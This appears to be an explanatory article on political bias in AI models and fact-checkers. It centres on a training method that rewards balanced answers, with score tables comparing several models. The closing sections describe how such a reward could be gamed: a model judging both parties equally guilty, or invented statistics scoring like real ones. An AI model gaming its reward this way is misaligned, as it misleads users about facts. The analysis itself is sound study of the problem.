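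Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which Phan and colleagues reproduce, has a related weakness. When a user asks for the case for a position, including an "empirical" position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would make and finish with opposing views or disputes about the evidence. That works well for someone preparing for a debate, but someone who asks for "the evidence that" a claim is true in order to find out whether it is would get the case for it first and the objections at the end.

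The executive order has its own definition of neutrality, and its main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is associated with the left. Developers can comply with part of the order's neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts, but Grok's missing line shows the limits of relying on disclosure. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to write the two principles into contracts, and it relies mainly on documentation and user feedback. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to show that its model makes equally few mistakes about each party's claims.

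In the Stanford study, people found models' answers less slanted and more trustworthy when the models had been told to be neutral. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warned that what users see as neutral may not be factually correct, Harrison reports. In *PolBiX*, similar instructions did not reduce the bias in models' verdicts.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, tried to train the bias out of models. Their method, published in May 2026, targets differences in how a model treats comparable subjects. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it gave a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

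The team took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick the roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in Western politics. From these it made two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for an answer that takes a side, as in "Tell me how bad aggressive climate policies are for the economy". The other was open-ended, as in "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

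For each open-ended prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, with secret instructions to slant one left and the other right while seeming neutral and making no incorrect claims. Qwen3 14B, the model being trained, then answered the prompts, and Gemini graded its answers.

On the open-ended prompts, Gemini placed each answer on a scale from the left-leaning reference to the right-leaning one. An answer in the middle earned 4 points, one that leaned somewhat to either side earned 2, and one as slanted as a reference earned 1. Gemini also graded substance, giving 3 points for a real conclusion, 1 for a noncommittal answer and 0 for a bare list of facts. The reward was the product of the two scores.

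| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, only lists facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores stops the model from earning points with bland answers. It also means that a somewhat slanted answer that reaches a conclusion earns more than a balanced answer that doesn't.

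For prompts that asked the model to take a side, the reward depended only on how fully it did what the user wanted. Scores ranged from −4 for gibberish to +2 for a well-supported case that also addressed strong counterarguments. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored highly.

To test the result, the team wrote 1,000 pairs of requests about 50 matched subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 graded how evenly each pair of answers treated its two subjects and how helpful each answer was. In both columns, 100% is the best score.

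| Model | Even treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A small model thus outperformed every larger one in the test. Anthropic's system prompt made Claude's answers more even-handed but less helpful by about the same amount, while training improved both even-handedness and helpfulness. Training also raised Qwen's score from 82% to 98% on a separate even-handedness test that Anthropic designed.

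The scores depend on the AI judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the score for even treatment after training was 45.2% instead of 61.5%, but the trained model had the highest average score with each of the four judges the team used. The definition of "balanced" also depends on AI, because it means halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote. When the team tried GPT-5.5 as the writer, only 44.6% of its pairs differed enough to be usable. If a writer's right-leaning answers were milder than its left-leaning ones, the trained model would learn a midpoint that slanted to the left.

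The method probably takes few resources by the standards of post-training, since it uses about 1,000 prompts and no human ratings. But Gemini has to grade every practice answer, and the paper doesn't report how much computing the method requires. It also doesn't report whether training raised or lowered the model's accuracy on factual questions, which matters more for fact-checking.

This training might make a model fairer when arguing either side of a dispute but less accurate when checking facts. When a prompt asked for one side, an answer that argued the opposite scored −2, even if the evidence supported that answer. The grading instructions also reward specific dates and statistics without telling the judge to check them, so an invented statistic could score as well as a real one.

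### When the evidence is unequal

A fact-checker can treat two parties equally without losing accuracy, but it becomes less accurate if it has to produce equal results for parties that make different numbers of false claims. In the earlier example, parties A and B each made 100 claims, of which 50 of A's and 30 of B's were false. A perfect checker would flag 50 and 30. If its developer, worried about accusations of bias, trained it to flag 40 claims from each party, it would have to pass at least ten of A's false claims and flag at least ten of B's true ones. Flagging any other equal number would also produce at least 20 mistakes, because a checker that flags k claims from each party makes at least |50 − k| + |30 − k| mistakes, and that sum is never less than 20.

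Something similar can happen within a single answer. If one party's account of an event rests on court records and the other's on a rumour, an answer halfway between them is wrong. The list of bias techniques that Phan and colleagues gave the judge includes false balance, which they define as giving equal weight to unequal arguments. They also argue that their method affects only the contested gap between left and right, not consensus positions. But the highest reward still goes to the midpoint, and their tests would not detect a model that had moved there from the correct answer.

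For fact-checking, a safer target would be to give the same verdict on the same evidence. A developer could take an accusation against a Democratic senator, replace the name with a Republican's throughout the claim and its supporting documents, and reward the model for reaching the same correct verdict both times. Su and colleagues trained two models similarly, using swapped reliability labels, but the training worked only for the smaller one. The developer should also include pairs in which the evidence against one senator is stronger, and reward the model for giving different verdicts. Otherwise the model could earn the full reward by always judging both parties equally guilty.
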